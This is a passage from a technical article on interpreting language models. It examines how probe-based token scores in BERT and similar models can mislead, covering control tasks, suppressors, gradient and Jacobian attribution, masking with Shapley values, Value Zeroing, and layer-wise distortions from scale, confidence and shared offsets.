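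Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching a state into the model recovers the solution to a task. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

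Mohebbi and colleagues did not use a control task, and the original design doesn't fit their setting. Giving each sentence a random label wouldn't work, because no probe could predict the labels of new sentences. One could instead randomly label each word singular or plural, then give each sentence the label that most of its words have. If a probe on BERT's averaged vectors learned this almost as well as real object number, its success on object number might also come from counting words.

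But no control task would reveal a suppressor. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That would be correct in the example with tokens A and B, because A encodes the property. The weights (1, −1) involve no memorising and work equally well on new sentences, but B's score is still misleading.

### Retraining on a tenth of the data

Mohebbi and colleagues did run a control on the scores themselves. They retrained the probes on 10% of the training data (10,000 sentences) and compared each sentence's token scores with those from the original probes. The reasoning is that a strong regularity in the vectors should show even with few examples, whereas a pattern the classifier had to memorise should not. The table gives the correlations, averaged over sentences and then over layers, and the Pearson correlation for the best layer.

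| Task | Mean Pearson | Mean Spearman | Best layer, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Object number | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Tense | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Swapped words | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Swapped clauses | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

They concluded that the results rule out a major role for the classifier. The check tests for memorising, but only weakly if the probes were linear. A linear probe for a two-class task has 769 parameters, so even the reduced training set has 13 sentences per parameter.

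Retraining the probe and comparing the scores does not reveal suppressors, because a suppressor is itself a regularity in the vectors. As long as the noise in two tokens is correlated, a probe trained on any sufficiently large sample will learn the same subtraction. A probe trained on a tenth of the sentences in the example would again learn weights close to (1, −1), token B would again score about −3, and the correlation between the old and new scores would be close to 1. Haufe and colleagues (2026) warn that an attribution method that consistently highlights a suppressor may convince its users that the suppressor is indispensable evidence.

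The correlations for object number and swapped clauses are also too low to carry much weight. If the best of twelve layers reaches 0.91 for object number and the mean is 0.60, the other eleven average about 0.57. Two quite different probes could produce such a figure. Suppose that the token vectors in a sentence vary a lot in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 10, and little in another, with a standard deviation of 1. Two probes with the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, but the correlation between their scores is

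$$\frac{100 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 25}{100 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 25} = 0.6$$

because the first dimension dominates both. BERT's upper layers do have a few dimensions with extreme values at separators and punctuation. A useful baseline would be the correlation between the scores of probes trained on unrelated tasks.

Mohebbi and colleagues also count all their analyses without a classifier, such as the cosine distances and the t-SNE plots, as controls. These analyses are relevant to suppressors because they use the token vectors directly, without any learned weights. They cover the swapped words, the conjunctions, the separator, the full stop, "the" and ##s, but not "a" or "an", so the evidence that "a" encodes the object's number comes only from the scores, on one of the two tasks with the lowest average correlations.

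A probe trained on one token's vector alone can test this. In the example, a probe on B would do no better than guessing, whatever score B gets in the full sentence. Klafka and Ettinger ran this kind of test for "the" and found that its vector encodes the object's number, though in short artificial sentences. If a probe on the vector of "a" also beat guessing in the benchmark's sentences, "a" would not be a pure suppressor.

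## Tracing the information back to the input words

Suppose the vector at "a" in "The farmers sold a horse that was lame" has a high score for "singular" at layer 8. The gradient score used by Mohebbi and colleagues takes this vector as given, so it can't show whether the information about grammatical number came from "a" itself or from "horse". Researchers can look for the source by differentiating the vector with respect to the input words, or by hiding words and observing what changes.

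### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how strongly each token vector in BERT depends on each input embedding, which is a token's starting vector with its position vector added. The derivative of one 768-dimensional vector with respect to another is a matrix of 768 × 768 numbers, called a Jacobian. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, reduces each Jacobian to its norm, a measure of its overall size, and divides by the sum of the norms for all inputs:

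$$c^{\,l}_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input embedding of token $i$, and $h_j^l$ is the vector of token $j$ at layer $l$. The result is input $i$'s share of that vector's total sensitivity. It has no sign, because a token vector is not a decision that a word could support or oppose. Brunner and colleagues consider the dot product of gradient and embedding the natural choice for explaining a decision.

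They applied the method to 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens per pair:

| Layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens with another input as largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An equal split among 58 tokens would give each input 1.7%, so even at layer 12 a token's own input typically has about six times that share. The figures were only slightly higher for sentences averaging 11 tokens, so long inputs are not the main reason they are low.

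The figure for layer 1 seems to contradict *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, which found that most of a token vector still comes from itself after one attention step. Much of the gap may arise because the earlier study summed the other tokens' contributions and measured the length of the result, whereas Hidden Token Attribution adds their norms. In a text of 58 tokens, a share of 30.6% means that the average contribution from another token has a norm one twenty-fifth as large as that of the token's own contribution. The 57 norms add up to 2.3 times the token's own. If the contributions point in unrelated directions, however, they largely cancel, and the length of their sum is about 0.3 times the token's own.

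In the upper layers, the vectors of prepositions, conjunctions and determiners such as "a" keep less of their own input than those of nouns, verbs and adjectives do. The nearest neighbours contribute most at every depth, although the share of distant words grows in the upper layers. A noun right after an article is therefore a likely source of the information in the article's vector.

However, an input token's share of the sensitivity does not measure its share of the information. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from token vectors back to input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding in the same sentence. At the last layer, this identified the correct token 93% of the time, even though the token's own input had a median share of only 10.7% of the sensitivity. The norm covers all directions in which the vector can change, but a word's identity or grammatical number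 may depend on only a few of them.

*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) checked the method on single attention heads. A head only forms a weighted average of its inputs, so its attention weights are a good reference for how much each token vector contributes. In 90% of heads, the attributions correlated with the weights at over 0.85. This supports the method for a single attention step, but not for a path through twelve layers, where errors in the linear approximation can accumulate.

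Pascual and colleagues then traced each head's output back to the input words instead of to the vectors just below it. In the last four layers, the median correlation between these attributions and the attention weights was under 0.25. An attention map at layer 10 therefore shows which vectors a head attends to, but gives little information about which words their content came from.

They also found that heads attending mainly to the separator draw on words from the whole input, and concluded that BERT uses the separator to store general context. This conclusion is less secure because the shares are normalised to add up to one, however small the head's output is. Bondarenko and colleagues found that separators have small value vectors in heads that leave a token unchanged. The output of such a head could draw on the whole sentence and still add almost nothing to the token vector.

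### Multiplying by the input and decomposing layers

Like the plain gradient, Hidden Token Attribution leaves out what the input vector contains. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) therefore multiplies the derivatives by the input vector before taking the norm. It does this one layer at a time, from the vectors of layer $l-1$ to those of layer $l$.

Both versions require a lot of computation because a backward pass gives the derivatives of only one output number. A full Jacobian takes 768 backward passes for every token vector. Computing the maps for 256 short texts took Modarressi and colleagues about two hours on one graphics card.

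Their alternative, GlobEnc, takes less compute and needs no derivatives. The output of attention is a sum with one term per token. GlobEnc adds the token's vector from before attention to this sum, then applies the layer's two rescaling steps to each term separately. The norm of each resulting term measures how much one token contributes to another. GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because the network's nonlinear function can't be split into one term per token. Computing the maps for all the decomposition methods in the comparison took five seconds.

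To get from single layers to the whole network, GlobEnc uses a technique called rollout, which multiplies the layers' contribution tables:

$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

For example, if 30% of the vector for "a" comes from "horse" in one layer, and half of the full stop's vector comes from "a" in the next, then "horse" contributes 15% of the full stop's vector through this path. Rollout adds up the shares from all such paths. Since the tables contain only sizes, rollout can't represent two paths that cancel each other.

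Modarressi and colleagues tested GlobEnc against gradients in BERT models fine-tuned for three classification tasks. They compared its scores for the opening token, which the classifier reads, with gradient-times-input scores for the decision. The rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.78, compared with −0.11 to 0.12 for rollout on raw attention weights. When they included only the first of the two rescaling steps, the correlation fell to between −0.21 and 0.08, because the steps contain a few extreme weights that roughly offset each other. GlobEnc is therefore a good substitute for gradients in this setting, but agreement between the two methods can't show that either finds the words the model relied on.

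### Carrying the probe's gradient down to the words

A probe makes the full Jacobian unnecessary. A linear probe reads only one direction of the average, so the only derivative needed is that of its logit $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J_{ji}^{\top} w, \qquad J_{ji} = \frac{\partial h_j^l}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum covers all positions $j$ because word $i$ may have influenced every token vector. One backward pass computes the result for all words. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) similarly differentiates a single token vector's projection on a chosen direction with respect to the input embedding.

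The dot product of this gradient with the embedding gives a signed score for the word, $t_i = x_i \cdot \partial z/\partial x_i$. If BERT's layers were linear and had no constant terms, each token vector would be the sum of $J_{ji}\,x_i$ over all words. The layer-local scores and the word scores would then be the row and column totals of one table. Here is an invented example for three tokens, with scores for "singular" and the factor $1/n$ left out:

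| Vector at | From "a" | From "horse" | From the full stop | Score of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "horse" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Full stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of the word | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

At the probed layer, the vector at "a" has the highest score, but most of that score comes from the input word "horse". The full stop contributes nothing as an input, although its vector has a positive score. The vector scores and the input word scores are two breakdowns of the same total.

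In the real BERT, the totals no longer match exactly because the layers are nonlinear. This nonlinearity can also cause saturation and noisy gradients, which a linear probe avoids. The gradient also includes a word's effect on attention weights. "Farmers" could get a high score because it changes how much the article's vector takes from "horse", even if nothing from "farmers" itself reaches the probe. GlobEnc excludes this effect by treating the attention weights as fixed.

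BERT rescales each input embedding to a standard size before the first layer, so making an embedding 1% longer has essentially no effect on later layers. If a researcher takes the gradient and the embedding before this rescaling, their dot product is therefore practically zero for every word. Taking both after the rescaling avoids the problem.

The same shortcut works for a language model's own output. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026) choose a direction $v$ in the space of the model's final vector and score each input token by $\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$, the largest shift along $v$ that a small change of fixed size in the token's embedding can cause. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than half as long as the forward pass.

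Liu and colleagues propose three choices for the direction $v$. The first corresponds to the score of one chosen next word. The second is the direction in which a small change most alters the model's whole distribution over next words. The third is the direction of the final vector, whose length controls how confident the prediction is. They also allow any other direction, so a probe's weights could serve as $v$, though they did not test this.

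To evaluate the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. They did this on two datasets with six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The best of the three scores significantly outperformed the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 settings, but the advantage came from the two directions that describe the whole distribution. The score for one chosen word, the closest equivalent of a probe's logit, did better than gradient times input in six settings and worse in the other six. Using a norm instead of a signed product therefore brings no clear gain for a probe and loses the sign.

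Another way to attribute a probe's output to source words is to split each attention head's contribution by source token, as Popovič and Färber (2026) do in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*.

### Hiding words and retraining the probe

Acs and colleagues also used masking to trace the grammatical information in their 247 probing tasks, which cover 42 languages. Each probe classifies a target word using only that word's vector, a learned mixture of all the layers of multilingual BERT. Any information from other words must therefore have reached this vector through token mixing.

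They divided each sentence into nine positions relative to the target: the target itself, each of the three words on either side, everything further left and everything further right. To remove a position, they replaced its words with BERT's mask token. For each task, they ran an experiment with each of the 512 combinations of visible and hidden positions.

They used Shapley values to divide the credit, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let $A(S)$ be the accuracy when only the positions in the set $S$ are visible, and let $N$ be the set of all nine. A scale from 0 to 100 then gives the value of each combination:

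$$v(S) = 100\cdot\frac{A(S) - A(\varnothing)}{A(N) - A(\varnothing)}$$

The Shapley value of position $i$ is the average amount by which it raises this value when it joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the positions could be revealed:

$$\varphi(i) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{8}{|S|}}$$

Suppose "a" and "horse" are the only two positions and either is enough for full accuracy. Hiding one doesn't lower accuracy, so a test that hides one word at a time would score both at zero. Shapley values average each word's contribution over both orders of revealing the words. Each word contributes 100 if revealed first and 0 if revealed second, so each gets 50.

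The table shows averages over all tasks. XLM-RoBERTa is another multilingual BERT-style model, and the last row shows a character-level recurrent network trained only on the probing data.

| Model | Target word | Words to the left | Words to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 58.9% | 24.3% | 16.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.4% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| Character network | 79.0% | 15.7% | 5.3% |

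About two fifths of the credit in BERT thus goes to context. Left context contributes more than right context in 172 of the 247 tasks. Nothing in the architecture favours either side, and models with random weights don't show this imbalance. Acs and colleagues attribute the imbalance to language, where grammatical features seem to spread from earlier words to later ones more often than the reverse. Their sample is mostly European, and Slavic languages make up almost a third of the tasks.

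The exceptions to the average pattern are good evidence that the method finds real sources. For Hindi proper nouns, most of the credit goes to the word after the noun. The noun's own share is about −12%, meaning that showing it to the probe lowers accuracy on average. Hindi nouns take a special form before postpositions, which explains why the next word is so informative. For German nouns, the preceding word contributes more than the noun, as expected in a language where the article often carries the only visible mark of case.

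### What masking can show and where it misleads

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a word, while masking removes the word. Masking can therefore detect a contribution that the gradient misses because the output has flattened. It can also reveal when other words supply the same information. When Acs and colleagues masked only the target word, the accuracy of the probes on multilingual BERT fell from 90.4% to 75.8%. The drop is less than a third of the probes' margin over always guessing the most common label, which would be right 41.0% of the time. The target's Shapley share is about twice as large because it includes cases where those other words are masked too. A single gradient can't show what would remain if several words were removed together.

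Masking, like gradient scores, can give credit to suppressors. In the earlier example with the informative token A and the suppressor B, a linear probe can classify at most 75% of cases correctly from A alone and 50% from B alone, but 100% from both. The Shapley values are 75 for A and 25 for B. A probe with a hidden layer could memorize the four values of A here, and B would then get zero. Acs and colleagues' probes have a hidden layer, but this would not help in general, because real noise takes more than two values.

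The more common objection is that masked sentences are unnatural. BERT's training hides 15% of the tokens, while the 512 combinations hide half of the nine positions on average. Acs and colleagues masked words in the probes' training sentences as well as the test sentences, so the probes could adapt, but BERT stayed frozen. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from BERT producing unusual vectors for masked sentences rather than from missing information.

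The problem is worse for models that have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to fill in masks at every position, and argues that its mask embedding is a learned representation of missing information. GPT-type models have no equivalent, because they are never trained to treat zero vectors or padding as a missing word. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues tested models of this type by replacing tokens with zero vectors, though they repeated the tests with padding tokens as a check.

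Even a familiar mask may not remove the information. If a mask replaces "horse" in "The farmers sold a horse that was lame", BERT can still infer from "a" and "was" that the noun is singular. The vector at "a" may then encode the singular just as strongly, even if that information normally comes from "horse".

Masking a word also changes its query and key vectors, and with them the attention pattern of the whole sentence. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* therefore proposes Value Zeroing, which sets the word's value vectors to zero in one layer but keeps its query and key, so attention in that layer stays the same and only the word's contribution disappears. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's original output vector and the altered one. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses this method to follow, layer by layer, how much each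 cue word contributes to a target word's vector.

Masking is also limited by the computation it requires, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional position. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation for language models by using a set of ablations to learn how much weight to give each attention head. The weighted attention performs about as well as methods that need many ablations for each new text.

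### Where gradients and masking disagree

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares the two kinds of evidence on sentences where a single cue word determines the form of a hidden word. It also trains probes to read the grammatical number from the vector at the hidden word's position at each layer, to see whether the scores follow the flow of information. The more weight Value Zeroing gave the cue word in a layer, the better the probe did there, with a rank correlation of 0.65. For gradient times input, the correlation was −0.96. The paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers.

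Those gradients can also be read another way, because they run from BERT's final output down to the token vectors of each layer. Once the grammatical number has reached the hidden word's position, later layers depend less on the cue word's vector. A low gradient at the cue word can therefore be correct even while the probe's accuracy keeps rising. Value Zeroing measures what a layer moves into a vector, whereas these gradients measure what the rest of the network still uses from each position. A gradient from the vector at the hidden position down to the input words would be a fairer comparison.

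The paper also replaces each input word with a marker for an unknown word and records how much probability the correct form loses. Scores combined across all layers correlate poorly with these losses. Value Zeroing has the highest rank correlations, at 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. The gradient methods have lower correlations, and GlobEnc's is close to zero despite its high agreement with gradients in its own evaluation. In one example sentence, hiding the subject "pictures" removed almost all of BERT's confidence in the plural verb, but the gradient methods tended to highlight another noun, "hat".

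These correlations are less discouraging than they look. Suppose a method always ranks the cue word first, as the hiding test does, and the order of the other words is random in both rankings. The expected rank correlation for $n$ tokens is then only

$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

which is 0.27 for ten tokens, roughly the length of the paper's example sentences. Value Zeroing may therefore find the cue word nearly every time. A better comparison would count how often each method ranks it first.

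Gradients and removal agree better in larger language models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the two datasets, removing the tokens with the highest gradient-times-input scores hurt the prediction about five times as much as removing random ones. These tests used gradients to explain the model's own next-word prediction, so they don't show that gradients would work equally well for a probe.

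Some results appear to conflict because they measure different quantities. By Hidden Token Attribution, a word's own input has a median share of 10.7% in its last-layer vector, but by Shapley values it gets 58.9% of the credit. Hidden Token Attribution covers everything that can change the vector, while the Shapley values cover only what helps to predict one grammatical feature from a mixture of all layers. This difference may also explain why Pascual and colleagues found that words on the left and right contribute about equally after layer 4, while Acs and colleagues found an advantage for the left. A vector can take in equal amounts from both sides even if the left side is more informative about grammar.

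Applying both methods to the same probe would remove this ambiguity. For the vector at "a" in layer 8, a researcher could trace the gradient of its projection on the probe's weights back to the input words, then mask "horse" and measure how much the projection changes. If "horse" has a high gradient score and masking it lowers the projection, the grammatical number probably came from the noun. If the projection stays the same, either the number came from the article or BERT derived it from the other remaining words. Klafka and Ettinger's sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", allow a cleaner test because masking "judge" removes the only word that shows the object's number.

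## Why scores from different layers are hard to compare

A researcher may know which words the information at "a" came from and still not know whether the vector at "a" matters more at layer 8 than at layer 2. Scores can rise or fall from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to how much information a vector holds. This complicates comparisons such as the one Mohebbi and colleagues make when they note that the scores of "and" and "but" increase through the layers.

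### A different probe in every layer

Each layer has its own probe, so the scores at layers 2 and 8 come from two different functions. Two probes can rank tokens differently even if the token vectors are identical in both layers. Suppose that two dimensions of the averaged vector record grammatical number equally strongly, and that their noise has a correlation of 0.9. If the noise in the second dimension has a 10% larger standard deviation, the best linear probe gives the first dimension 22 times as much weight as the second. In a layer where the first dimension is the noisier one by the same amount, the two weights are swapped. Now suppose one token has the vector (1, 0) in both layers and another has (0, 1). The first token scores 22 times as high as the second in one layer and 1/22 as high in the other.

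Differences in scores between layers can fairly be judged against the differences between two probes on the same layer. For object number, the original probes' scores had an average correlation of only 0.60 with those of probes retrained on a tenth of the data. So if the scores at two layers correlate at 0.60, the difference may come from the probes alone. Mohebbi and colleagues trained every probe three times, so they could have measured this variation without further training.

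Scoring every layer along one fixed direction avoids this problem but can hide changes in the early layers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how much an ablation changes a language model's vectors at each depth, and how much of that change lies along the direction from which the model reads its output. The size of the change was roughly constant after the first tenth of the layers. The part along the output direction was small for the first half, then grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of layers. Scores along this direction would make the early layers look almost empty, even though the ablation changed their vectors about as much as the later ones.

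A third option is to train a single probe on a weighted mixture of all layers. If layer $\ell$ has the learned weight $a_\ell$, the probe's logit is

$$z = b + \sum_{\ell} \frac{a_\ell}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot h_i^{\ell}$$

Each term is the contribution of one token at one layer, and all of them explain the same output. *LAYA* (2025) presents a network that combines its layers with learned attention weights. The paper uses gradient times activation in a similar way as a baseline, scaling the layers' scores to add up to one. But neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so the probe's weight can shift between them as easily as between the two dimensions in the example. A low score for layer 5 may only mean that the probe gets the same information from layer 6.

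### Scale

The vectors in one layer may be longer than those in another. If every token vector doubles and the probe's weights halve, the probe gives the same answers. For example, the weights (2, −1) and the token vector (3, 1) give a projection of 6 − 1 = 5, and so do the weights (1, −0.5) and the vector (6, 2). The gradient-times-activation score therefore doesn't change, but the length of the gradient falls from 2.24 to 1.12. A researcher who compared plain gradients would conclude that the probe had become half as sensitive, even though only the scale had changed.

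In real models, the scale of the vectors can differ several-fold between layers. In GPT-2 and most newer language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the vectors in this stream grew in length by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. BERT is less prone to this growth because it rescales the sum at the end of every layer.

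Scale can also jump from one layer to the next. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the extremely large values in some language models' vectors arise at a single layer, and the running sum then carries them to later layers. Their size depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

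The gradient-times-activation score is unaffected by the scale of a layer's vectors only if the probe's weights fully compensate for it, and weight decay can prevent this. Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights, so when the vectors are twice as long, the penalty for the same logits is a quarter as large. Training therefore produces larger logits and more confident predictions, even though the probe's input contains no more information. Rescaling every layer's vectors to the same typical length before training the probes avoids this problem.

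*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) controlled for vector length in a study of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its vectors. It compared directions from four depths between 50% and 87.5% of the network, after rescaling each to the length of the one at 75%. The effect under study still peaked at 75% and was still larger in late layers than in early ones, so longer vectors could not have caused this pattern.

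### Confidence

For a two-class probe, the scores of Mohebbi and colleagues include the slope $y(1-y)$ as a factor, where $y$ is the probability of the correct class. The slope is 0.24 when $y$ is 0.6 and 0.0099 when $y$ is 0.99. If $y$ is 0.6 in one layer and 0.99 in another, a token with the same projection in both would score about 24 times lower in the second.

In practice, a more confident probe also has larger projections, which partly makes up for the smaller slope. If the bias is zero, the average projection equals the logit, which is 0.41 at a probability of 0.6 and 4.60 at 0.99. Multiplying these logits by the slopes gives average scores of 0.097 and 0.045. The evidence for the correct class is 11 times stronger at 0.99, but the average score is less than half as high. Under these assumptions, the average score rises with the probability up to about 0.82 and then falls.

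This could distort the results for swapped words, where the probe's accuracy rises steeply in the lower layers and its confidence presumably rises too. Differentiating the logit removes the slope, but the size of the logit still depends on weight decay and how long the probe was trained. Dividing the projections by the standard deviation of the logit over the test set puts them on a similar scale in every layer.

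The sentence-length probes don't have this problem because they output a number of words. Once divided by the number of tokens, their raw scores are also in words in every layer, so sentence length is the only task where absolute contributions might be comparable across layers. But Mohebbi and colleagues published only normalised scores for it.

### The shared offset

Layers also differ in what all their token vectors have in common. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), the three tokens had projections of 2, −1 and 2, and the logit was 1. Suppose we add (0, 1) to every token vector and 1 to the bias. The projections become 1, −2 and 1, which average 0, and the bias brings the logit back to 1. Each sentence still gets the same logit as before, but in this one the middle token has gone from least to most important by absolute value.

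The table extends the example to a larger offset. In each row, the bias changes so that the logit stays at 1.

| Bias | Projections | Shares by absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −2, 1 | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 0 | 2, −1, 2 | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| −9 | 11, 8, 11 | 37%, 27%, 37% |

A large offset also makes the shares more even. If a heatmap shows a few strong tokens in one layer and a nearly uniform colour in another, the only difference may be that the second layer has a larger offset. An offset never changes the order of the signed scores, because it adds the same number to every projection.

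Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They shifted the pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer's biases, which left the predictions and the plain gradients unchanged. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero each gave different heatmaps for the original and adjusted networks. With a suitable shift, they could make a hand-drawn cat appear in the heatmap for a digit.

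Integrated gradients with an all-black image as the baseline were unaffected by the uniform shift because black shifts along with the other pixels. But this version also failed when the pixels were shifted by a checkerboard pattern. A method that takes its reference point from the covariance of the data gave the same heatmaps throughout. It uses the same covariances as the activation patterns of Haufe and colleagues.

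Kindermans and colleagues created their offsets on purpose, but language models already have large offsets, which differ from layer to layer. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) computed an average vector for each of many common tokens over a large body of text. Averaging these vectors gives a shared vector, and the typical distance between it and a token's average shows how much the tokens differ.

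| Model and layer | Length of shared vector | Typical distance from it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

In GPT-2's last layer, the shared vector is more than three times as long as the typical difference between tokens. The vector's effect on a probe's scores depends on its projection onto the probe's weights, which could be close to zero even for a long vector. A researcher can compute this projection with one dot product per layer.

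Averaging token vectors over a sentence makes their shared offset more prominent, because the differences between tokens partly cancel out and the offset does not. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports this effect in a measure of how much vectors from different languages share the same neighbours. Subtracting each layer's mean changed the measure's peak by at most 0.010 for word vectors, but by up to 0.127 for averaged sentence vectors. The change was largest in the models whose vectors share the strongest common direction.

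The same correction works for probe scores. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average of all token vectors at layer $\ell$, the centred score is $w \cdot (h_i - \mu_\ell)$, and the logit becomes

$$z = (b + w \cdot \mu_\ell) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot (h_i - \mu_\ell)$$

The term in brackets is the logit that the probe gives to an average vector, and the scores show how each token moves the logit from that value. An offset changes $h_i$ and $\mu_\ell$ by the same amount, so it cancels. In the example, if the three tokens were the whole dataset, every row of the table would have the centred scores 1, −2 and 1.

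### Outlier dimensions

Much of the offset may lie in very few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and calculated how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine similarity of their vectors. An average near zero means the vectors of random tokens point in unrelated directions. The table gives their results for BERT.

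| Layer | Average cosine similarity | Contribution of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.07 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 81% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% |

An outlier dimension distorts comparisons of cosine distance between layers. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. If both also have the value 3 in a third dimension, the distance falls to 0.1, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged. Mohebbi and colleagues compare curves of cosine distance with the probes' accuracy. The outlier dimension is strongest at layer 11 and could account for part of the shape of these curves. Their comparison of swapped words with other words in the same layer is less vulnerable to this distortion, because both groups have the same offset.

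Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a trend across layers can disappear after a correction. In earlier work, similarities between word vectors from the last layers of BERT and other models hardly matched human judgements, as if those layers had lost the words' meanings. After standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the last layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones. The dimensions that had dominated the similarities had little influence on the models' predictions, though this mismatch between dominance and influence was less extreme in BERT's last layer.

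Subtracting the mean is the only step of standardisation that directly matters for a linear probe's token scores. It removes an offset that only the bias could compensate for, and the token scores don't include the bias. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation changes the scale, which the weights can compensate for. The division still helps when the probe uses weight decay, because without this scaling the penalty favours dimensions with large values.

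### The same position at different depths

Even after researchers correct for scale, confidence and offset, the score of "a" can rise from layer to layer without the word "a" becoming more important. Suppose the projections at layer 1 are 4 for "horse" and 0 for "a". By layer 5, attention has moved half of the information from "horse" to "a", and both have a projection of 2. The average is the same, so the logit is too. The score of "a" has risen from 0 to 2, but the whole contribution still comes from the input word "horse".

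BERT mixes information between tokens in all of its layers, so a curve of probe scores over depth tracks a position whose content changes from layer to layer. To make claims about words, researchers have to trace each layer's score back to the input separately.

### What normalising repairs

Normalising the scores within a sentence, so that their absolute values add up to one, removes every factor common to all the tokens, including the slope $y(1-y)$, the factor $1/n$ and the overall size of the logits. It doesn't remove the offset, as the shares in the offset table show, and it doesn't affect differences between probes or token mixing.

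Converting contributions to shares also discards the total. Suppose the separator contributes 2 at a low layer and all other tokens together contribute 8. At a high layer, the separator contributes 1 and the others together contribute 1. The separator's share has risen from 20% to 50%, but its contribution has halved. This may have happened with sentence length, where the separator and the full stop lead the ranking in the upper layers while accuracy falls. We can't tell from the published shares whether these tokens gained information, kept it, or lost it more slowly than the rest.

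Shares also don't show how much contributions cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4 have shares of 56% and 44%, the same as contributions of 5 and 4, even though the first pair sums to 1 and the second to 9. Dividing by the signed total instead would give the first pair shares of 500% and −400%. Another convention divides by the largest score in each layer, which gives some token the value 1 in every layer, even one where the probe does no better than chance.

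### Masking with a learned baseline

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, measure the importance of a token vector in a unit that means much the same at every layer, namely the probability that the model needs it to keep its output. Their method, differentiable masking or DiffMask, trains a small classifier for each layer that reads the hidden states and decides which ones to keep. It replaces the rest with a learned vector $r_\ell$:

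$$\hat{h}_i^{\ell} = k_i\, h_i^{\ell} + (1-k_i)\, r_\ell$$

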